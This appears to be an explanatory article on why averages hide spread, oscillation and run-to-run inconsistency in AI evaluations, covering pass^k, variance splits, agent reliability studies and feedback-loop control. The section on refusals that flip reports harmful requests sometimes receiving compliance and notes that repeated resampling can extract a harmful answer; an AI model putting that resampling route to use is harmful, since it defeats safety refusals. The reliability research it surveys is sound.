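# Average and distributional evaluation of AI systems whose behaviour swings around a target

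## What does an average leave out?

Distributional evaluation means reporting the spread and extremes of an AI system's results as well as their average. Developers, customers and regulators often see only an average, such as the share of test questions a model gets right, the share of dangerous requests it refuses, or the number of harmful answers per thousand. A single number is easy to rank and to compare with a requirement, but systems that behave very differently can have the same average. For example, a chatbot that should refuse about half of a set of borderline requests could refuse exactly half every week, or too many one week and too few the next. Over half a year, both patterns can give the same average.

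The *target* is the value or limit that a measured behaviour should meet, and the *deviation* is the measured value minus the target. With a target of 50, a score of 60 has a deviation of +10 and a score of 40 has a deviation of −10. The *mean* is the ordinary average, the sum of the values divided by how many there are. Deviations keep their signs, so +10 and −10 cancel when averaged.

*Variance* measures how far values lie from their own mean. It is the average of the squared differences between each value and the mean. Squaring removes the minus signs, so differences above and below the mean don't cancel. The square root of the variance, the *standard deviation*, is in the same units as the score. Variance doesn't measure distance from the target, which is the deviation. For example, a system that scores 60 every week against a target of 50 has zero variance and a constant deviation of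 +10.

The *distribution* of a set of results consists of all the values that occurred and how often each one did. A histogram shows the distribution as bars, one for each value or range of values, and the height of each bar is the count.

*Drift* is a lasting movement in one direction over time. *Oscillation* is repeated movement above and below a target that, unlike random variation, follows a pattern in time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a proposal for how companies should handle updates to the models they rent, similarly distinguishes temporary performance fluctuations from a provider's silent updates, which can change a model's behaviour permanently.

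Telling drift from oscillation takes a series of measurements. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two measurements can't show whether this was a lasting change or one half of a swing.

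### Three averages inside one score

Suppose a laboratory runs 500 prompts through a model ten times each, every week for half a year, and publishes one score. That score averages over prompts, over repeated runs of the same prompt, and over weeks, and each of these averages can hide a different fault.

Averaging over prompts hides uneven competence. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) used five families of language models to measure how evenly performance was spread across the subject areas within each of 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Where it was uneven, the overall score was more likely to overstate how broadly competent the models were. When they pruned the over-represented areas, scores shifted substantially on the uneven benchmarks and stayed comparatively stable on the even ones, so part of the overall score came from the mix of questions.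 Averaging over users can likewise hide bad results for some people behind good results for many.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark built around repeated runs, argues that a single mean over all the runs hides the difference between a system people can rely on and one that is right only on average.

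Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, supplies the bookkeeping:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Two models can both average 80% on ten questions in different ways. The first always gets the same eight right and the same two wrong, while the second gets each question right four times out of five. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the total variance is 0.16 for both (0.8 × 0.2), but all of it is between questions for the first model and between attempts at the same question for the second. People using the first model can learn which questions not to give it. People using the second can ask several times and take the most common answer, which wouldn't help with the two questions the first model always gets wrong.

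Real results show milder versions of the same contrast. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at a single table question than at a single logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another than from one logic question to another.

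### Four systems with the same mean

The third average, over time, differs from the other two because weeks come in an order. In an invented example, four systems each receive a weekly score for 26 weeks, and the target is 50.

| System | Weekly scores | Mean | Variance | Four-week moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 every week | 50 | 0 | Always 50 |
| B | Thirteen 40s and thirteen 60s in random order | 50 | 100 | Moves about irregularly |
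| C | 40, 60, 40, 60 and so on | 50 | 100 | Always 50 |
| D | Thirteen 40s, then thirteen 60s | 50 | 100 | 40 at first, 60 at the end |

A, B, C and D have the same mean, so anyone who saw only the means would take them for one system. The variance separates A from the rest, since B, C and D miss the target by 10 points every week and have a standard deviation of 10. Neither the variance nor the histogram separates B, C and D from one another. Their histograms are identical, with thirteen weeks at 40 and thirteen at 60, and shuffling the weeks would not change them, because a histogram counts values without recording their order.

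The usual way to restore information about time is a moving average, which replaces each week's score with the mean of that week and the few weeks before it. Analysts use it to smooth out noise, but it smooths C far too much. Every four-week window holds two 40s and two 60s, so the average is always 50 and C's chart becomes identical to A's. The moving average works well on D, where the first ten windows average 40, the next three average 45, 50 and 55, and the last ten average 60. B falls in between. About two in five of its windows should average exactly 50, and about one in ten should average 40 or 60 by chance.

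C's swing disappears from the chart because the four-week window covers exactly two of its two-week cycles. Any other even number of weeks would flatten it too. A three-week window would alternate between 46.7 and 53.3, a swing that is visible but much smaller than the real one. So a smoothed chart can hide a regular swing completely while showing a slow one, and nobody can tell from the chart alone that this has happened.

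D's 26 weekly scores fit both one full cycle of a slow oscillation and a single lasting shift. If D is oscillating, its score will fall back to 40 in week 27 and stay there for thirteen weeks, whereas after a lasting shift it will stay at 60. Statistical tests for order in time cannot distinguish the two without more weeks of data.

A real model has behaved somewhat like C. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, and graded all 6,930 answers. The mean grade was 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no detectable drift. Weekly averages stayed close to that figure, but daily averages varied visibly. In a Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular cycles, a daily rhythm that itself changed over the week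 accounted for about 20% of the variance in average performance. Together the cycles spanned 0.139 points from peak to trough, about 14% of the scale. Each weekly average covers one whole weekly cycle, so the weekly averages are nearly flat for the same reason that the four-week window flattened C.

The study is careful but covers only one problem and one version of one model. One of the cycle lengths was 30.9 hours, where the theory predicted about 28. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the difference to limited resolution. The study had no target, so the grades swung around their own mean. The cause they propose, that providers sacrifice quality when their servers are busy, remains a hypothesis.

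Other evidence on variation over time is mixed. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran just over a hundred everyday tests on leading models once a day from 17 to 31 August 2026. Scores changed enough from day to day that the top three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5) frequently swapped places. With one run a day, however, a change over time is hard to separate from ordinary randomness between runs. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4.1's mean results stayed fairly stable over five days, although it answered faster at the weekend. Those results cover only successful runs, and five days are too few to reveal a weekly cycle.

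### When spread does harm

The mean leaves out nothing that matters when harm is proportional to the signed deviation from the target. Suppose the weekly score is a system's running cost in thousands of dollars, against a budget of 50. A week at 60 and a week at 40 together cost the same as two weeks at 50, and all four systems cost the same over the half-year.

Harm often grows faster than the deviation, though. A system that is 20 points off may do more than twice the damage of one that is 10 points off. A graph of harm against deviation then curves upward like a cup, and mathematicians call such a function convex. Johan Jensen proved in 1906 that for any convex function

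average harm ≥ harm of the average deviation

and with a graph that curves all the way along, the two sides are equal only if the deviation never changes. This is Jensen's inequality. Anyone who works out the harm from the average deviation will therefore tend to get too low a number, and the more the system swings, the larger the shortfall.

The simplest case is harm equal to the square of the deviation, where the shortfall has an exact size. Write each week's deviation as the mean deviation *m* plus a remainder *r*. Its square is *m*² + 2*mr* + *r*². The remainders average zero by construction, so the middle term drops out of the average, and what is left is

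average squared deviation = (mean deviation)² + variance

This gives 0 + 0 = 0 for A and 0 + 100 = 100 for B, C and D. The mean deviation is zero for all four, so the harm calculated from the mean is also zero.

A fifth system, E, scores 60 every week. Its average squared deviation is also 100, but all of the harm comes from the mean, a term statisticians call squared bias, and none from the variance. The repair depends on which term the harm comes from. Lowering every score by 10 points would fix E completely but double the average squared deviation of B, C and D to 200.

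*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to the errors language models make over repeated attempts at the same task. It defines "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. This is 0 for a model that always goes wrong in the same way and 1 for a model whose errors all come from inconsistency. E would score 0 and the three swinging systems would score 1. Hägele and colleagues point out that bias is defined only relative to a target, so evaluators can use the split only after they have said what the system ought to do.

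Many safety limits are one-sided, meaning that only results above the limit do damage. The natural measure for these is the *positive part* of the deviation, which equals the deviation when it is above zero and is zero otherwise. A averages 0 on this measure. B, C and D average 5, because half their weeks run 10 over and the other weeks count as zero rather than offsetting the excess. Tail measures put even more weight on bad results by averaging only the worst few per cent.

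These calculations all give B, C and D the same harm because they ignore order, but the people affected may well feel a difference. Suppose the score is the number of reports that an AI moderation tool passes to human reviewers each week, and the reviewers can clear 50. Under C, ten reports are left over after each heavy week, and the team clears them in the following light one. Under D, the reviewers have spare time for thirteen weeks and then fall ten reports further behind every week, until 130 are waiting at the end of the half-year.

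### The research case against single numbers

*Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz, 2023) argues against reporting single numbers for recommender systems, the software that chooses films, songs or news for people. It objects that evaluation by means treats users as interchangeable and reduces behaviour over time to one figure, either a single day's measurement or an average over a period. Two systems with equal means can give people very different experiences, and there is no "average user" to whom the mean applies.

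One case study compares an existing film recommender with a proposed replacement on 1,500 test users. The mean quality score rises from 0.057 to 0.061. Most users get better recommendations from the new system, but about 30% get worse ones. In an example from search engines, two systems differ by 0.003 on average. The difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but the gap never exceeds 0.04 on any query, and searchers would be unlikely to notice it. Another pair differs by 0.06 on average, which is not significant, even though the gap on individual queries runs from −0.6 to +0.4.

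Looking at the distribution can also strengthen the case for a change. In the film study, most of the improvement went to women, whom the old system had served worse, and men had no average loss. When Ekstrand and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times, the overall gain was unstable, but the gap between men and women still narrowed. A developer who had looked only at the significance test for the main score might have rejected the new system.

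The paper offers an argument with an illustration, but does not show that teams who look at distributions make better decisions. It acknowledges that distributional evaluation takes more computing, makes reports longer and judgements harder, and tempts evaluators to search through subgroups until one looks good. It recommends that evaluators still report the mean, as one summary among several and for comparison with older results. For systems already in use, it also recommends monitoring the distributions over time, since overall performance can hold steady while the underlying results change.

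## How much does the same AI system vary from run to run?

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as filling in a web form or issuing a refund. An agent given the same task five times may succeed three times and fail twice, even though nobody has changed it and no attempt influences the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes this kind of variation to the random choice of words, the hardware, chance events in the agent's surroundings and the grading procedure.

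Suppose two agents both succeed on 70% of attempts across 100 tasks. The first has an independent 0.7 chance of success on every attempt at every task, while the second always succeeds on the same 70 tasks and always fails on the other 30. One measure that separates them is *pass^k*, introduced in 2024 with the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The first agent's pass^5 is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. The second agent's is 0.70, because it scores 1 on 70 tasks and 0 on the other 30.

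The fixed agent is easier to repair, because its developer can find the 30 failures by running each task once and then look for what they have in common. It is also easier to restrict, because a company can give those 30 tasks to people and use the agent for the rest, where it never fails. Removing any 30 tasks from the coin-flip agent's workload would still leave it failing 30% of the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws the same distinction and objects that standard accuracy scores don't distinguish the two kinds of agent. In practice, restriction works only if the company can recognise when a new task resembles one of the 30.

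The coin-flip agent benefits more from retries. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, called *pass@5*, is 0.998, while the fixed agent's is still 0.70. But retrying helps only when someone can tell a good result from a bad one and a failed attempt does no harm, unlike a wrong refund, which a second attempt doesn't undo.

The two agents also differ in error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0.7 for the coin-flip agent and 0 for the fixed one. Hägele and colleagues measure this share on a single model by varying the prompt's worked examples and the random choice of words, whereas classical studies retrain the model many times. They point out that a model can make fewer errors and still have a higher error-incoherence. For example, if the coin-flip agent's success rate rose from 0.7 to 0.9 on every task, its error-incoherence would also rise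 to 0.9.

### Separating tasks from attempts

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) models agents with two levels of chance. Picking a task fixes the agent's probability of success on it, which is not known exactly but stays the same across attempts. Each attempt then succeeds or fails independently with that probability. The variance splits into a between-task part and a within-task part, as in Wang's formula for questions. On a task with success probability *p*, the within-task part is *p*(1 − *p*). This part accounts for all of the coin-flip agent's variance and none of the fixed agent's.

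When an evaluator averages over M randomly chosen tasks with N attempts at each, the two parts shrink at different rates:

variance of the average score = (between-task variance + average within-task variance ÷ N) ÷ M

Extra attempts reduce only the within-task part of the uncertainty, so even after ten thousand attempts at each of 20 tasks, the evaluator would still be unsure how the system would do on a new task.

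Evaluators have to work out pass^k for each task before they average. Raising the overall mean to the fifth power gives the correct pass^5 for the coin-flip agent, but it gives 0.17 instead of 0.70 for the fixed one. For a single task, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If four out of five attempts succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, and this shortcut is too high on average, again because of Jensen's inequality.

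Real agents fall between the two extremes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks with full, partial or no credit. The variance in scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so about 22% of the total variance came from run-to-run differences.

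Sonnet passed 19.3% of individual attempts. A coin-flip agent with that success rate would pass a given task five times in a row only about three times in 10,000, but Sonnet did so on 12 of the 87 tasks (13.8%). It passed another 12 at least once but not every time. The median task's score had a standard deviation of 0.007 across attempts, compared with 0.350 for the tasks whose result changed. Sonnet therefore behaved much like the fixed agent on most tasks and more like the coin-flip agent on a minority.

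### When opposite movements cancel

Sediqin and colleagues also compared five agents on 50 tasks from the same benchmark. They drew the 50 at random from the 87 of the benchmark's 108 tasks that Sonnet had completed five times, balancing the draw by difficulty and earlier result. A task counted as varied if its five results didn't all fall in the same band (pass, partial credit or fail). The share of tasks that varied was 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% for Claude Opus 5, 24% for Muse Spark 1.2, 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 46% for Sonnet 4.6.

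Almost none of this variation showed up in the averages. When Sediqin and colleagues compared the five repeats with an earlier recorded run, the mean change over all tasks was +0.03 or less for every agent. For Sonnet, gains on some tasks largely cancelled losses on others. Among its tasks that varied, the five that had passed in the recorded run fell by 0.31 on average, the nine with partial results fell by 0.25, and the nine that had failed rose by 0.47. These changes add up to −1.55 − 2.25 + 4.23 = +0.43, or less than 0.01 per task across all 50 tasks.

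Chance alone would produce a mean change near zero, whether the agent is steady or erratic, so this result doesn't show that something in the agent balances gains against losses. When repeat runs vary, a recorded pass must have at least one lower result among its repeats, and a recorded failure must have at least one higher result, as Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge. If the recorded run was just another random attempt, the lucky passes and unlucky failures should roughly offset each other.

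The percentages of varied tasks are uncertain too. Sonnet's 46% came from one of two rounds of runs under the same configuration. In the other round, 25.3% of the 87 tasks varied. At that rate, a random draw of 50 tasks should have contained about 13 that varied, but Sonnet had 23. Sediqin and colleagues report both rounds and conclude that a verdict from five repeats is only a sample.

Results were similarly unstable on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, 27% to 42% of tasks switched between pass and fail over five runs. Those runs came from a public leaderboard, so each submitter chose the settings.

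An average can also hide opposite changes on individual tasks during training. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards successful attempts, on 507 tasks from five business settings. The mean pass rate rose in every setting, by 0.039 to 0.145, but the pass rate on individual tasks rose for 291 and fell for 126. Many of these 417 changes were probably due to chance, since only 164 had a 95% interval that excluded zero. With only one attempt per task, the study could not have distinguished real declines from noise.

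### Are more capable agents more consistent?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. There were 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench. Where providers allowed it, they set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. The remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding differences when a busy server groups requests differently.

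Their definition of consistency has three parts with equal weight:

- *Outcome consistency* measures whether the agent gets the same result each time. For a task with success rate *p* it is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time.
- *Trajectory consistency* measures whether the agent takes the same kinds of action, and in the same order.
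- *Resource consistency* measures whether the time, cost and number of calls to outside services stay similar.

The coin-flip agent scores 0.16 by the first formula, and the fixed agent scores 1. With only five attempts per task, the coin-flip agent's observed success rates would scatter around 0.7 and its average score would be about 0.33, so a small number of runs makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score means little without a success rate.

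Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness to disturbances, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run, but in a different order.

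Faulty answer keys don't seem to explain the inconsistency. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the study kept the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy but didn't reliably raise consistency. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one version of the surrounding agent software for each. Its current version corrects a mistake that readers found in how an earlier version calculated outcome consistency.

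Sediqin and colleagues found mixed results on whether newer models vary less from run to run. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5's outcomes varied on 38% of tasks, up from 22% for Opus 5, but on Terminal-Bench, Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5.

### Why attempts at the same task differ

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. It reports that one strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. The paper tests three suspected causes of this inconsistency: randomness, ambiguous instructions, and plans that vary between attempts.

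One test set the temperature to zero on three smaller models and removed the effects of grouping requests on a server. Pass^3, the chance that three attempts at a task all succeed, rose from 0.125 to 0.180 for OpenCUA and from 0.152 to 0.205 for UI-TARS, but fell from 0.222 to 0.166 for Qwen. If the model's own randomness had been the only cause of variation, repeated attempts would have given the same result and pass^3 would have equalled the mean success rate. It stayed below the mean for all three models (0.180 against 0.259 for OpenCUA, for example), so something else was still making the results vary.

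The remaining tests used larger models. The table gives pass^3 for each.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Original instructions, cosmetic changes to the screen | 0.416 | 0.557 | 0.355 |
| Clarified instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Retries with explanations from a simulated user | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |
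| Clarified instructions and a plan refined over two rounds | 0.651 | 0.662 | 0.424 |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, although Kimi gained little. The clarifications drew on the scripts that graded the tasks, so the agents learned what the grader would check, and ordinary careful wording might help less. The mean success rate also rose, from 0.576 to 0.681 for GPT-5, so part of the gain in pass^3 came from solving more tasks on average. Explanations after a failure added more. All three models did worse when they had up to five retries but were told only that they had failed, with pass^3 reaching 0.557 for GPT-5, 0.668 for Claude and 0.496 for Kimi.

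The evidence on varying plans is weaker. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues extracted a plan from earlier attempts, had the agent follow it, and refined it once more. Compared with clarified instructions alone, this helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude slightly worse. They suspect this is because Claude often solves tasks by writing code, whose effects their automatic reviewer had trouble detecting. They call variation in strategy a key driver of unreliability, but Claude's result doesn't support that. The plans also relied on correct labels for which earlier attempts had succeeded, which an agent in ordinary use would often lack. Both the retries and the refined plans carry information from one attempt to the next, unlike the repeated runs elsewhere in this section.

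### Refusals that flip

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that initialise random sampling) at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label.

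Two of the models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, had almost the same refusal rate (79.3% and 78.5%), but the label changed on 27.3% of requests for Llama and 18.4% for Gemma.

These figures combine the effects of temperature and chance. At a constant temperature of 1.0, 12.6% to 23.6% of requests received more than one label over five answers, compared with 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature zero. Some of this variation was grading noise. At least 9 of the 81 changes that Larsen counted for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero came from the labelling model alone, and using a different labelling model moved Llama's overall figure from 27.3% to 32%. A change from refusal to partial answer counts the same as a change from refusal to full compliance, so these percentages don't measure how often the models gave dangerous answers.

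Larsen found that the instability was concentrated in borderline requests. For 89% of copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword afterwards, so the categories are rough.

Someone seeking a harmful answer needs only one success, so pass@k matters more to them than the average. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, 20 independent tries have a 64% chance of producing at least one compliant answer. Larsen raises the possibility of such attacks but did not test them. Larsen's requests contained no text designed to defeat the models' safety training, and the largest model tested had 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), so the results may not carry over to leading commercial systems.

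### More variation than coin flips would give

The 64% figure and the calculations for pass^k and pass@k assume that attempts are independent and have a constant probability of success. *Overdispersion* means that results vary more than they would under this assumption. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek looked for overdispersion in results from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Their starting model calculates the probability of success from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Adding one parameter that allows more variation in results made the model fit both benchmarks markedly better. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty in the agents' scores.

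*HoF-Bench* (2026) applied the same method to AI tools that search for known software vulnerabilities. The version with extra scatter again predicted results better than the coin-flip version, by 155 points on a logarithmic scale (standard error about 21).

A better fit of this kind could mean that an agent's chance of success on a task shifts between attempts. It could also mean that the agent is consistently better at some tasks than its overall ability and their overall difficulty would suggest, which would appear as extra scatter even if its chance of success on each task never changed. The fit alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

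### Repeated runs and change over time

Repeated runs may not show how an agent's success probability shifts. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on even days and 0.5 on odd days, so that it swings around an average of 0.7. An evaluator makes ten attempts at one task and counts the successes. For an agent with a constant probability of 0.7, the count has a variance of 2.1. If the evaluator makes all ten attempts on one randomly chosen day, the swinging agent's count has a variance of 5.7, which looks like overdispersion. If the evaluator makes one attempt a day for ten days, the variance is 1.7, and the swinging agent looks slightly steadier than the constant one.

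Pass^k, outcome consistency and the split between tasks and attempts ignore order, so none of them can identify a pattern in time. Larsen's 20 answers to each borderline request varied by temperature and seed. They formed no sequence in time, so they are evidence of unordered variation, although Larsen describes the models as oscillating between refusal and compliance.

The gap between Sonnet's two rounds, 25% and 46%, could be chance, or something about the model or its servers could have changed between the rounds. Two rounds are too few to tell. Tschisgale and Wulff could detect GPT-4o's daily rhythm because they measured at regular intervals and each measurement was a batch of runs. They could use the spread within a batch to judge how much of the movement between batches could be chance.

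## How does a feedback loop come to swing around its target?

In a *feedback loop*, measured results change the system that produces the next results, whereas repeated runs of an unchanged agent don't influence one another. The moderation tool's reviewers, for example, can clear 50 reports a week. Suppose the company counts the reports every week and then adjusts the tool's threshold, which sets how bad a post must look before the tool reports it. The company raises the threshold after a week with too many reports, and lowers it after a week with too few because harmful posts go unreviewed while reviewers sit idle.

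Control theory is the engineering study of feedback loops. In their textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) credit feedback with keeping steam engines, aircraft and blood sugar steady despite disturbances, but warn that it can also cause oscillation or even runaway behaviour. A few loops simple enough to work out by hand show how this happens, although real AI products may resemble them only loosely.

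### Gain and delay

Write e(t) for this week's deviation and e(t+1) for next week's. Suppose each adjustment lowers the count by k times the latest deviation. The number k is the *gain*, the size of a correction relative to the deviation that prompts it. The next deviation is then

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t)

With a gain between 0 and 1, the deviation shrinks every week and never crosses the target. A gain of exactly 1 removes it in a single step. Between 1 and 2, every correction overshoots, so the deviation changes sign each week while getting smaller. At 2, it keeps changing sign without shrinking, and above 2, it grows with each correction.

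Corrections often arrive late. If a new threshold takes an extra week to reach the tool, each change in the count answers the deviation of the week before:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1)

The table shows both loops starting from a deviation of 10. The delayed loop begins with two weeks at 10 because the first correction has not yet arrived.

| Gain | No delay | One week of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 (settles) | 10, 10, 8, 6 (settles) |
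| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 (settles) | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5 (shrinking swings) |
| 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0 (settles at once) | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 (repeats forever) |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 (shrinking swings) | 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5 (grows) |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 (repeats forever) | 10, 10, −10, −30, −10, 50 (grows) |

A gain of 1 corrects the deviation perfectly when there is no delay, but with the delay the count never settles. In units of the first deviation, the delayed series is 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. The count is on target in the third week, but the next correction to arrive was ordered in the second week, when the count was still too high, so it pushes the count below the target. The same thing then happens in the other direction. The mean deviation over the six weeks is zero. The root-mean-square deviation, which is the square root of the average squared deviation, is √(4/6),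 or about 0.82.

The points at which the delayed loop changes its behaviour come from looking for solutions in which each deviation is z times the one before. Such a z must satisfy z² = z − k, so

z = (1 ± √(1 − 4k)) / 2

For gains above 1/4, the number under the root is negative, so the solutions are complex numbers. They describe a series that swings, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √k each week. The swings therefore shrink for gains between 1/4 and 1, stay the same size at 1 and grow above 1. With a second week of delay, swings begin at a gain of about 0.15 and start to grow at about 0.62, so longer delays require gentler corrections.

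*Damping* is whatever makes successive swings smaller. The simplest way to add it is to lower the gain, but this slows the response. Another way is to act on where the deviation is heading. Hägglund (2021), in *Automatic Control*, gives the example of a thick-bottomed pan, which keeps getting hotter after the cook turns down the heat, so the cook has to turn it down early. Åström and Murray point out that good thermostats do the same, switching the heating off before the room reaches the set temperature. In the moderation example, a company that kept track of corrections that had not yet taken effect would order one correction in the first week and none in the second. At a gain of 1, the deviations would then be 10, 10, 0, 0.

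The company doesn't fully control the gain, because the gain also depends on how strongly the tool responds to a change in the threshold, which can vary. Hägglund describes a tank that is narrow at the bottom and wide at the top. The same change in inflow moves the level faster when the tank is nearly empty than when it is nearly full, so a correction that works well at one level may be too strong at another.

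*Understanding and Auto-Adjusting Performance-Related Configurations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a feedback loop for server software that adjusts a setting, such as the maximum length of a queue, to hold memory use or response time at a goal. The loop first estimates from test runs how strongly the measurement responds to the setting. If the true response is three times the estimate, the gain is three times what the designer intended. The loop therefore makes smaller corrections whenever the estimate might be wrong by more than a factor of two, which keeps the gain from exceeding 2 and so rules out growing swings. Wang and colleagues also claim that the loop never overshoots when nothing disturbs it, but by the arithmetic above this requires a gain of 1 or less, and so an estimate that is not too low.

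### Why the average comes out right

Let u(t) be the threshold in week t. The company's rule is

u(t+1) = u(t) + η·e(t)

where η (eta) is the step size. If η is 0.1, ten reports too many raise the threshold by one point. If a one-point rise removes *b* reports, the gain is k = ηb. This is *integral correction*, an adjustment that accumulates past deviations and so keeps pushing until their sum stops growing.

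Engineers use integral correction because proportional correction alone leaves an error. Under proportional correction, the setting depends only on the current deviation, so if something outside keeps pushing the count up, some deviation has to remain to keep the correction in place. In an example from the second edition of *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50%, 33% and 17% of the original deviation uncorrected. Raising the gain further shrinks the remainder but makes the loop more oscillatory, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. Adding integral correction removes the remainder completely, but too much of it also makes the loop oscillate.

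The rule for u fixes the average deviation by simple bookkeeping. Each week's change in the threshold is η times that week's deviation. When these changes are added up from week 1 to week T, all the thresholds in between cancel, which leaves

u(T+1) − u(1) = η × (sum of the T deviations)

and, after dividing by ηT,

mean deviation = [u(T+1) − u(1)] / (ηT)

The right-hand side contains only the first and last thresholds, the step size and the number of weeks, so someone who knows these can calculate the mean deviation without the weekly counts. If the threshold stays between 0 and 10 and η is 0.1, the mean deviation can't be further from zero than 100/T, which is 3.8 reports after half a year and 0.5 after 200 weeks. As long as u stays bounded, the mean approaches zero as T grows, whatever path the deviations take.

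A good long-run mean therefore shows only that the setting in such a loop has not diverged, not that it is steady. In the six-week series, the mean after 100 weeks is 0.01, but the root-mean-square deviation is still about 0.82.

Åström and Murray prove the textbook guarantee for integral correction, which is that if the loop reaches a steady state, the deviation there must be zero. In the first edition they add that there may be no steady state because the loop may be oscillating. The identity for the mean also covers an oscillating loop, but it guarantees much less because it constrains only the sum of the deviations.

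*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) contains a proof of the same identity for adaptive prediction sets, ranges of likely answers that widen after each miss and narrow after each hit. The share of misses minus its target equals the starting level of the control setting minus its final level, divided by the step size times the number of updates. Tu and Giesecke note that users can read the final level directly, so the identity gives the exact average error after the fact. A guarantee in advance requires proof that the level stays within bounds.

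### When the setting reaches a limit

Most settings have limits. The moderation threshold can't go below zero, where the tool reports every post it suspects. Suppose the tool does this for ten quiet weeks and still produces only 30 reports a week. The rule then gives a threshold of −20, which the company can handle in two ways.

The first is to clip the stored value, so that u returns to zero whenever the rule would make it negative. Clipping can only raise u above what the rule gives, and the equation for the mean becomes an inequality:

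mean deviation ≤ [u(T+1) − u(1)] / (ηT)

The bound now works on one side only. The mean can't stay far above the target while u is bounded, but it can stay far below for as long as the quiet period lasts. Learned safety penalties, which can't be negative, have the same one-sided form. An upper bound is what matters when the target is a limit on harm, but it is only half of the guarantee needed when missing the target in either direction is harmful.

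The second way is to hold the actual threshold at zero but let the stored total fall to −20. The identity then stays exact. But when traffic recovers to 60 reports a week, the total rises by only one point a week, so it takes twenty weeks to return to zero, and only then can the threshold begin to rise. The reviewers fall ten reports further behind in each of those weeks, until 200 are waiting. Over all thirty weeks the mean deviation is exactly zero, because ten weeks at −20 cancel twenty weeks at +10.

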